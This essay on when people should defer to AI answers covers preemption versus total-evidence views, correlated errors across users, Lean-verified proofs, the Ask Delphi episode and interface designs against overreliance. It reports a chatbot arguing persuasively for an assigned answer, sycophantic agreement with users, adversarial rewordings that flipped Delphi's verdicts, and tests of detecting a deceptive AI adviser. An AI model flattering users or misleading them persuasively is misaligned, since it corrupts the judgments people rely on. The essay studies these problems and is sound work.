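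Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can be instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and when Jones and colleagues did this, the model argued persuasively. Users therefore need to know how often the system is right on questions like theirs, as with an instrument, and whether anyone gains from the answer, as with a speaker. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the ways we judge more familiar sources don't carry over easily. For example, careless writing may warn a reader about a website, but a chatbot's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones.

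A chatbot's statements about its own experience are an extreme case. Petruzella points out that training can shape a model's claims to be conscious, its denials and its expressions of doubt, so none of them is clean evidence. Petruzella also thinks it inconsistent to accept a model's word on history but dismiss everything it says about its inner states. The two cases differ in a relevant way, though, because researchers can mark history answers right or wrong but have no answer key for reports of experience. Petruzella grants that such a difference exists but considers it less decisive than it looks.

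### Letting a verdict replace your own reasons

Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that if a source is better placed than you to answer a question, its belief should replace your other reasons on that question instead of being added to them. She adapted this *preemption thesis* from the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, that even thermometers and GPS systems can count as authorities in this sense. Zagzebski adds that trust between people makes human authority stronger than a navigation system's.

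She supports this mainly with the *track-record argument*. Suppose you and an authority each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The authority is right 90% of the time and you are right 60% of the time. Your errors are independent, meaning that whether one of you is wrong doesn't affect the chance that the other is.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority is right** | 54 | 36 |
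| **Authority is wrong** | 6 | 4 |

If you always adopt the authority's answer, you get 90 right. The two of you disagree on 42 questions, of which you are right on 6 and the authority is right on 36. If you use your own answer on a random half of those 42, you gain 3 right answers and lose 18 on average, which leaves you with 75. You do best by always deferring unless you can tell which 6 disagreements you are right about.

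The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that people can also suspend judgment, which avoids a false belief but may mean missing a true one. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that you should then do the same. With an AI, this reply works only if the system indicates when it can't answer reliably. A system that answers every question with equal confidence gives its users no signal to suspend judgment.

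In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger criticizes the thesis, particularly for cases where you and the authority already agree. If you reached the right answer for good reasons, it seems strange to discard those reasons on learning that an expert agrees.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons even when the expert's claim sounds absurd. On this view, the layperson's sense that a claim about physics is ridiculous is one of the reasons to be replaced. That is sensible in physics, where the truth often does sound ridiculous, but only if the layperson has first identified a genuine expert.

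### Weighing the verdict with your own evidence

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the replacement view to AI and rejects it. Lange worries that a system's successes will make it look infallible, that people who get their information from such systems won't notice when that information has been corrupted, and that users who give up their own reasons may get none in return. The last worry applies more to a program that only labels a scan "cancer" than to a chatbot, which will readily give reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer. Lange also suggests that AI authorities work without social or economic pressure, which is true of the software but not of the company that trains it.

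Lange's alternative is the *total evidence view*, on which an AI's answer is one reason to weigh with your others. You should withhold or reconsider deference if

- the question lies outside the subjects on which the system has proved reliable,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or
- you have reasons of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

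Otherwise you should defer.

The arithmetic is simple if prior odds are even and errors are independent. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and says yes, while you are right 60% of the time and say no. The AI's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and yours multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. The odds are therefore

1 × 9 × 2/3 = 6,

which is a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. Now suppose the AI's accuracy on this question is only 55%. The odds become

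(0.55 / 0.45) × 2/3 ≈ 0.815,

and the probability of yes falls to 0.449. You should now lean slightly toward your own answer.

An overall score can hide this difference, as it did for the chatbot that was better at programming than at tenancy law. Lange's first condition addresses this problem. The condition matters more for a chatbot than for most experts because people ask the same chatbot about tax, poetry and chest pain.

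In the first calculation, weighing and replacement both lead to yes. They differ only in confidence, since someone who discarded their own opinion would stay at 0.9. If you had agreed with the AI, weighing would have raised the probability to 0.931, which supports Jäger's complaint that replacement throws away useful evidence. With even prior odds and only two opinions, weighing always favors the more accurate source, so outweighing a reliable AI takes further evidence. Six independent people who were each right 60% of the time and all said no would be just enough, bringing the probability of yes down to 0.441.

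Lange's view is therefore closer to Zagzebski's than it first appears. Both writers say you should follow a clearly superior source by default, and their practical disagreement is about how easily you may stop. The fourth condition is the easiest to abuse, because anyone with a hunch can decide that the AI has overlooked something. Xu's results suggest that a user who often invokes this condition is probably making things worse.

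Lange suggests giving the system your reasons and asking it to reconsider. This works best if you provide the missing fact, such as "I also take lithium", without your conclusion. If you ask "I'm sure this is safe, isn't it?", a model that tends to please its users may agree with you. Its answer is then no longer independent of yours, and the calculation above no longer applies.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities by these standards. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its subject, continuing checks on its reliability, and ways for users to notice when something is wrong. A more capable model doesn't automatically meet these requirements, because it can be excellent at something nobody has properly tested.

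Lange also hopes that weighing an AI's output will keep doctors and other professionals in practice, so that they can still catch its mistakes. That depends on how they weigh it. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's result gets practice, but one who looks only for reasons to reject the result may get very little.

### When millions ask the same system

The six people in that calculation could outweigh the AI only because they reached their opinions independently. If all six had asked the same chatbot, their opinions would have added nothing to its answer.

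Zagzebski argues that another person's belief always gives you some reason to share it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. Her claim is plausible when people have looked into a question themselves. But if three people repeat the same AI system's answer, you have heard only one opinion. The table assumes that each source is right 90% of the time, that prior odds are even, and that the system gives everyone the same answer.

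| Number who say yes | Probability of yes if they are independent | Probability of yes if all asked one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.900 |

A second company's model usually gives only a partly independent opinion, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Suppose each system is right 90% of the time, but whenever one is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the other is wrong too. If both say yes, the probability that they are right rises from 0.9 to 0.944, about half the increase that an independent second opinion would give.

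Deferring to an AI can also make a group less accurate even as it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors tend to cancel out. If everyone adopts the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%. Real voters are never fully independent, so the loss would usually be smaller. The group could avoid it by having everyone write down an opinion before consulting the AI, then adding the AI's answer to the count as five or six votes.

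Shared errors also change how harm is distributed. Suppose a million people want to know whether they can safely combine two common medicines. If each asks a separate adviser who is right 90% of the time, about 100,000 will get wrong advice, and many of them will meet someone who got different advice and begin to doubt their own. If they all ask one system with the same accuracy, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is. The expected number of people misled is the same, but in the bad case no one hears a conflicting answer. Once somebody discovers the mistake, though, the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

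An individual can still reasonably defer to the AI. A user who would otherwise be right 60% of the time does better with it. But the fact that millions of others got the same answer shouldn't make the user more confident, and a society that relies on one system needs some people to check its answers by other means.

### Proofs that don't depend on their author

Sometimes a result can be checked so well that nobody has to trust its author. In the autumn of 2026, AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, on which much of theoretical computer science had relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. According to the hypothesis, for some constant δ > 0, any method needs at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps to solve the hardest cases. Refuting it required a method whose exponent grows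 more slowly than *n*.

OpenAI's AI found a refutation, which was released on 26 October with a proof checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

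Before the proof, a layperson would have had good reason to doubt a chatbot's claim that the hypothesis was false, since under Lange's third condition people should hesitate when comparable authorities disagree. The Lean proof settled the matter without anyone having to decide whether an AI ranks above a professor, because Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

A checked proof gets its authority from the checking, so it is just as credible if its author turns out to be a machine or a liar, or if it was generated at random. The channeled texts relied instead on who was thought to have written them. Followers of Helen Schucman believed A Course in Miracles because they believed Jesus had dictated it, and they would have had much less reason to believe it if they had learned that she made it up.

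Some dependence remains, because most people can't read Lean code and have to trust that others ran the check. Somebody also has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the problem people cared about. But Hardwig's chain ends with evidence that any competent person can check again, including a rival who wants to find a mistake.

Earlier the same month, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November post from the Xena Project, reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers of the other 400 or so had to check the arguments themselves, wait for a mathematician to do so, or rely on the model's record.

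Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers a day later over a sign error. The true error rate may be higher than the 0.4% this implies, because nobody could have carefully read all the papers in a day. The withdrawals show that the same author can produce correct and mistaken work in one batch. A result is more likely to be true if a very capable model wrote the paper, but knowing the author doesn't tell a reader which papers contain errors.

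### Advice without a proof checker

Most questions people bring to chatbots have no equivalent of Lean. Medicine comes closest, though testing there mostly checks the method rather than each answer. Researchers can compare a system's readings of thousands of scans with later biopsies, and a patient can then rely on the result much as they would on a thermometer. Lange thinks narrow imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests come close to meeting the conditions for deference.

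A general chatbot consulted at home is harder to validate, because its answer depends on what a worried person remembers to mention. Recovery is a poor check because most illnesses clear up anyway, as they do for diviners' clients. It is better to ask what would show the answer to be wrong. If the answer is that a rash is an allergy and that an infection would cause a fever, the patient can check for a fever and a doctor can order a test. Hardwig warns patients against reading up on a problem and then diagnosing themselves, but they can still supply facts that only they know, and a reliable source such as a pharmacist can check a recommended dose within minutes.

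How much checking is enough should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Someone could reasonably try a harmless cream on advice that has a 0.857 probability of being right, but that probability is far too low for stopping a heart medicine.

Moral advice poses a deeper problem for the track-record argument. We can't say that an AI is right about morality 90% of the time unless we already know the right answers, and people disagree about those. Zagzebski nevertheless argues that it can be reasonable to take moral beliefs on authority, since we can recognize wise people and traditions. She grants that testimony can't give us moral *understanding*, although other people can help us reach it. Someone who refuses to lie only because a chatbot said lying is wrong may hold a true belief, but won't know what to do when a lie would save a life.

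Baril doubts that deference is always rational on moral and religious questions, because working out one's own beliefs about them seems an important part of living well, unlike working out train times. A reader can still use an AI as a source of arguments, since judging an argument doesn't require trusting whoever produced it. If a model's answer includes the claim that you would condemn a colleague for what you are about to do, you can confirm this by thinking about it. You can also ask the people your decision affects. If a chatbot playing Krishna produces advice that approves of killing, your horror is evidence against the advice, whereas a feeling that relativity is absurd is almost no evidence against the theory.

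Zagzebski offers another standard that could apply to moral and personal advice. A source has authority for you if the beliefs you take from it will survive your own conscientious reflection better than those you would form alone. This is a real check, but it is slow, and it is weaker with a chatbot you keep consulting, because the chatbot may also influence your later reflection.

For personal decisions, Lange's fourth condition nearly always applies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage has years of evidence but gives it only a few paragraphs, all from one side. Later events won't settle the question either, because the person never finds out how the other choice would have gone. Deferring is more reasonable on the parts that somebody can check, such as who would be liable for the rent or how long a divorce takes. On the rest, a friend who knows both spouses can say what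 the paragraphs left out.

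## Designing systems that users may treat as oracles

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) launched Ask Delphi, a website named after the Greek oracle, where anyone could type in a situation, such as ignoring a friend's phone call, and get a short moral verdict. AI2 (2021) presented it as early research toward more ethically informed and socially aware AI systems. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that AI2 intended the site mainly for researchers, but the public sent it three million different queries within a few weeks. Many visitors seemed to think AI2 was building an ethical authority. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called that reaction irrational. She compared training the system to teaching a child right from wrong, which nobody thinks makes the child an authority.

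Metz (2021) reports in *Can a machine learn morality?* that Delphi, a website named after the Greek oracle, answered a question about having an abortion with "Delphi says: you should." Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that they trained the language model behind the site on 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The model predicted what such people would say, and was correct for 92.8% of new examples from the same collection.

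Visitors soon found worse answers. A psychologist asked whether to kill one person to save others, and Delphi's answer was yes for 100 others but no for 101. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" to a question about genocide changed the verdict from wrong to okay. When a software developer asked whether she should die to avoid burdening her friends and family, the answer was that she should.

AI2 added filters to Delphi, changed "says" to "speculates", and posted a notice that the output "should not be used for advice for humans". Visitors also had to tick three boxes accepting the terms, according to *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a Carnegie Council essay by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan. The researchers then used 78,131 of the public's queries to train a version called Delphi+, which cut the error rate on a test about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The public demo has probably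 closed, since *delphi-ai*, an unofficial npm tool that depended on it, is now marked as permanently broken. In 2025 the team published its main results in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, which states that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions and leaves open whether a successor ever should.

Allen and Karlan point out that the people who exposed Delphi's flaws were trying to break it. Someone with a sincere question might never see a flaw, and might give the "moral oracle" some authority despite the disclaimer. Nobody seems to have measured whether the disclaimer or the word "speculates" changed what such users did with the answers.

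### Eight choices and what they target

A designer who wants to discourage undue deference has several options, and each targets a different source of authority.

| Design choice | Source of authority it targets | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and persona | Belief in a superior source | Behavior, for a warm tone but not for the name |
| First-person voice | The sense that somebody stands behind the answer | Behavior, but only in statements of uncertainty |
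| Stated uncertainty | Confident prose | Behavior |
| Links to sources | Answers that users can't check | Behavior |
| Several answers | The absence of disagreement | Behavior |
| Asking the user to judge first | Saved effort | Behavior and users' opinions |
| Splitting the task | The appeal of a finished answer | Behavior |
| Naming who is responsible | The impression that no person has a stake | Stated trust, in a small study of images |

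The name is the easiest of these to change. "Crowd Opinion Predictor" would have described Delphi better and attracted far fewer visitors. But a modest name may make little difference if the system answers in the same manner. In Yazan's experiment, a warm tone alone made people agree with wrong answers more often.

Designers might also remove the word "I" so that a program sounds less like a person, but this can backfire. Delphi gave verdicts such as "It's rude", without an "I", and so presented a guess about crowdworkers' opinions as a fact about the act. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and Delphi judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider this unclean. "Most of the Americans we paid would call this normal" would be clumsier, but it would make clear whose opinion users were getting.

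Using the first person can make a warning more effective. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The effect was weaker and statistically uncertain for impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". Perhaps readers think the first-person phrase is about this particular answer and the impersonal one is about the subject.

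Links work differently because they lead users to a source outside the system that they can check. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Welzel and Vincent describe another experiment in which they also encouraged people to rely on right ones. A link helps only if following it is easier than working out the answer. Someone asking about a deposit is more likely to read a link to one highlighted paragraph of a tenancy law than a link to all ninety pages. The system may also invent a source, so the designer should at least check that the page exists and contains the claim.

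Showing several answers reveals disagreement that a single answer hides. But Xu and colleagues found that participants gained mainly when the model's first choice was already right. They noticed that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct. Wrong suggestions also distracted people from careful reasoning, especially on tedious questions. Designers could shuffle the order of the answers, or show what evidence would favor each one.

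Asking users to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer preserves whatever they know independently. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, interface steps that make people think before they can continue. Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people disliked the most effective ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts, about nine on average, and sending people only the parts the model was unsure about. The model then combined all the partial answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches. It fell by about 42 points on a set of hard science questions and did not change on tests of whether an AI was behaving deceptively. In one deception test, the model had divided a conversation about gardening into questions about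 gardening, so nobody was asked whether the adviser was being deceptive.

Splitting questions into parts seemed to avoid the pattern in which people benefit only when the AI is right. But it's unclear how much of a finished answer people saw. According to the description of the method, they read the model's proposed answers to the parts, but according to the results section, they worked without those answers.

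Welzel and Vincent gave 47 people two writing tasks about a short story. People reused more of the AI's output when it gave a complete answer than when it gave only key points and a suggested structure. However, the complete answer always went with the analytical task and the outline with the creative one, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. A second interface showed writers how closely their text resembled the AI's. It seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tried it.

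### Questioning an AI's plan

Some AI systems now show users an *execution plan*, a list of the steps they propose to take. In principle, this lets users catch a misunderstanding early, but they may approve a plan as casually as they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extra question would help. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake that carried over into the draft.

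After a first look at the AI's plan, one group had to choose a step and state the assumptions behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted mistake.

People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest mistakes, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The results therefore support the abstract's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" only in comparison with the what-if question, not in comparison with no question.

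A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It found that people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The most likely explanation is a coding error. The simple averages rank the groups, from most to least accurate, as assumptions, both questions, no question, and what-if, while the adjusted analysis gives exactly the reverse order. The adjusted analysis also makes the tasks with planted mistakes look easier than those without, although the simple averages show that they were harder. Both reversals would occur if the researchers had accidentally modeled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a wrong judgment compared with no question, which would be the study's strongest result. The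 researchers could settle this by checking how they coded the outcome.

People did not find either question significantly more helpful than the other. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One person said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the list of possible assumptions that people could choose from, so users who relied on the list were letting the AI suggest which of its own assumptions to question.

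### Chat as the default

All these measures adjust a system that still answers in its own words. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that companies should stop treating conversation as the normal way to use AI. In their view, chatbots project confidence and authority but often fail people with complex or high-stakes needs. They also link the spread of chatbots to a loss of skills, more uniform knowledge and the concentration of economic power. They propose institutional safeguards and tools built for particular tasks.

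A tenant who wants to know when to give notice could use a form that asks for the date and type of the lease, calculates the deadline and displays the rule it used. The tenant could check each step, and wouldn't be tempted to ask the form for personal advice, such as whether to move in with a partner. But the tenant has to know that the form exists and that the problem is about notice. A chatbot can respond to a confused question by asking what the person means, which may matter most to people who know little about the law.

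The paper offers an argument but no experiment, and Ask Delphi doesn't fit the argument well. Delphi returned one short verdict on one situation, without any conversation, yet many visitors thought AI2 was building a moral authority. In a chat, they could have asked for reasons or objected. Removing the conversation probably reduces the authority a system gains by seeming like a warm companion, but it may increase the authority it gains from brief, impersonal pronouncements. Researchers could test this by presenting the same advice as a chat, a form and a one-line verdict, then counting how often people follow it when it is wrong.

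### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure can correct a false belief about who wrote a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is true. Labels slightly lower the ratings of some texts, and they can also distort how people judge other content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with those images, but more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made ones. The labels also made people more skeptical of true claims shown with labeled images.

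Readers can't treat a missing AI label as proof that a person made the work. LeeYouk describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labeled only 61% of the test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin.

LeeYouk's own study, from November 2026, tested *crediting*, which replaces the yes-or-no label with a record of how and why somebody used AI. Fifteen creators uploaded images about the US-Iran conflict. They could list the techniques they had used, attach prompts and mark the altered regions. Fifteen viewers examined posts with varying amounts of this information, along with each creator's history of disclosure. The viewers consulted the records, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed.

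That was a reasonable response, because an honest account of how someone made a picture of an explosion doesn't establish that the explosion happened. For a chatbot, similar credits could list the company's instructions, the pages it used and anyone who had paid for a recommendation. They would help expose hidden influence, such as a hotel's or a mortgage lender's, which the label "AI" doesn't reveal. But the study was small, used images and relied largely on self-reports, so it can't show whether credits would change whose advice people follow. Publishers may also be reluctant to provide them. In an earlier experiment that LeeYouk summarizes, detailed disclosures made news readers check sources more often but reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, although they had said they preferred the detail.

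Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for evident art and satire. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act also requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply.

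The rule for text is the most relevant here. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. In Goffman's terms, a principal can take the place of a label. This exception makes sense if the main worry is that nobody answers for the text. It does less for readers who want to know who composed it, since a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if its editors review it and take responsibility for it. A chatbot's private answers to users mostly fall outside the rule because nobody publishes them.

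### What developers have written down

Developers also publish rules for their models' behavior, and these rules affect more conversations than any label does. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should act and why. It says people can appropriately trust sources they can't verify, such as doctors and encyclopedias, when the source is reliable and they would stop trusting it if it weren't. This is close to Hardwig's view of experts. The constitution also warns that a model that talks with so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them toward its own views.

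OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on neutrality. Under the versions published in 2025, the assistant should not pursue its own agenda and should present the evidence on different sides of a contested question. Both documents rule out flattery. OpenAI's adds that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. Anthropic's also rules out encouraging reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection.

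The Model Spec tells the assistant not to claim confidently that it has or lacks subjective experience. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude is conscious, and it doesn't treat Claude's own reports as evidence because training has shaped them. A user whose chatbot claims to have awakened could reasonably discount the claim, since even the company that built the model wouldn't treat it as evidence. The Model Spec and Anthropic's guidelines also ask models to state their confidence honestly, so a model that follows them can't sincerely claim hidden knowledge.

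Both companies make an exception for role-play and let businesses give the model a persona, so a developer can build an app that speaks as Krishna without obviously breaking either set of rules. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. An outside group could test this by hinting to each model, in a hundred separate conversations, that it is a spirit, and counting how often it agrees.

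### The cost of too little reliance

Measures that make people hesitate over wrong answers may also make them hesitate over right ones. The Model Spec accounts for this by ranking a confident right answer above a hedged one and a confident wrong answer last. It recommends mentioning uncertainty when the uncertainty should affect what the user does.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Its user, who would get 60% right alone, replaces every hedged answer with their own.

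| Answers the system hedges | Right answers the user ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| All 1,000 | 600 |
| 150 chosen at random | 765 + 90 = 855 |
| 150, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones | 830 + 90 = 920 |

A user who takes constant hedging seriously loses 300 right answers. More likely, the user soon learns to ignore the hedging, and it achieves nothing. Hedging helps only in the last row, where the system hedges mostly on its wrong answers. This is hard to achieve. Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tests that confidence distinguished them no better than chance.

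A company that interrupts its users may also lose them to one that doesn't. One of the people Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues interviewed preferred no extra question, in order to "concentrate on the task without extra steps." A sensible compromise is to interrupt people only when a mistake would be serious, for example by asking someone who wants to stop a heart medicine what their doctor said. The designer can often judge the stakes from the user's question, even when the model's confidence is uninformative.

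Some religious users would object to the whole project because they want a voice of authority. A person who asks Krishna for guidance may find an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" useless or even insulting, and a designer who removes the reverence also makes a religious choice for them. Still, several of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed welcomed AI that explained the scriptures and were troubled only when it spoke as a god. To follow that distinction, an app could quote the Gita in Krishna's voice, with chapter and verse, then give its advice about the user's job separately, under the developer's name. The scripture would keep its authority, and the user could see which sentences came from a language model. Nobody has yet tested whether people would then weigh the advice more carefully.
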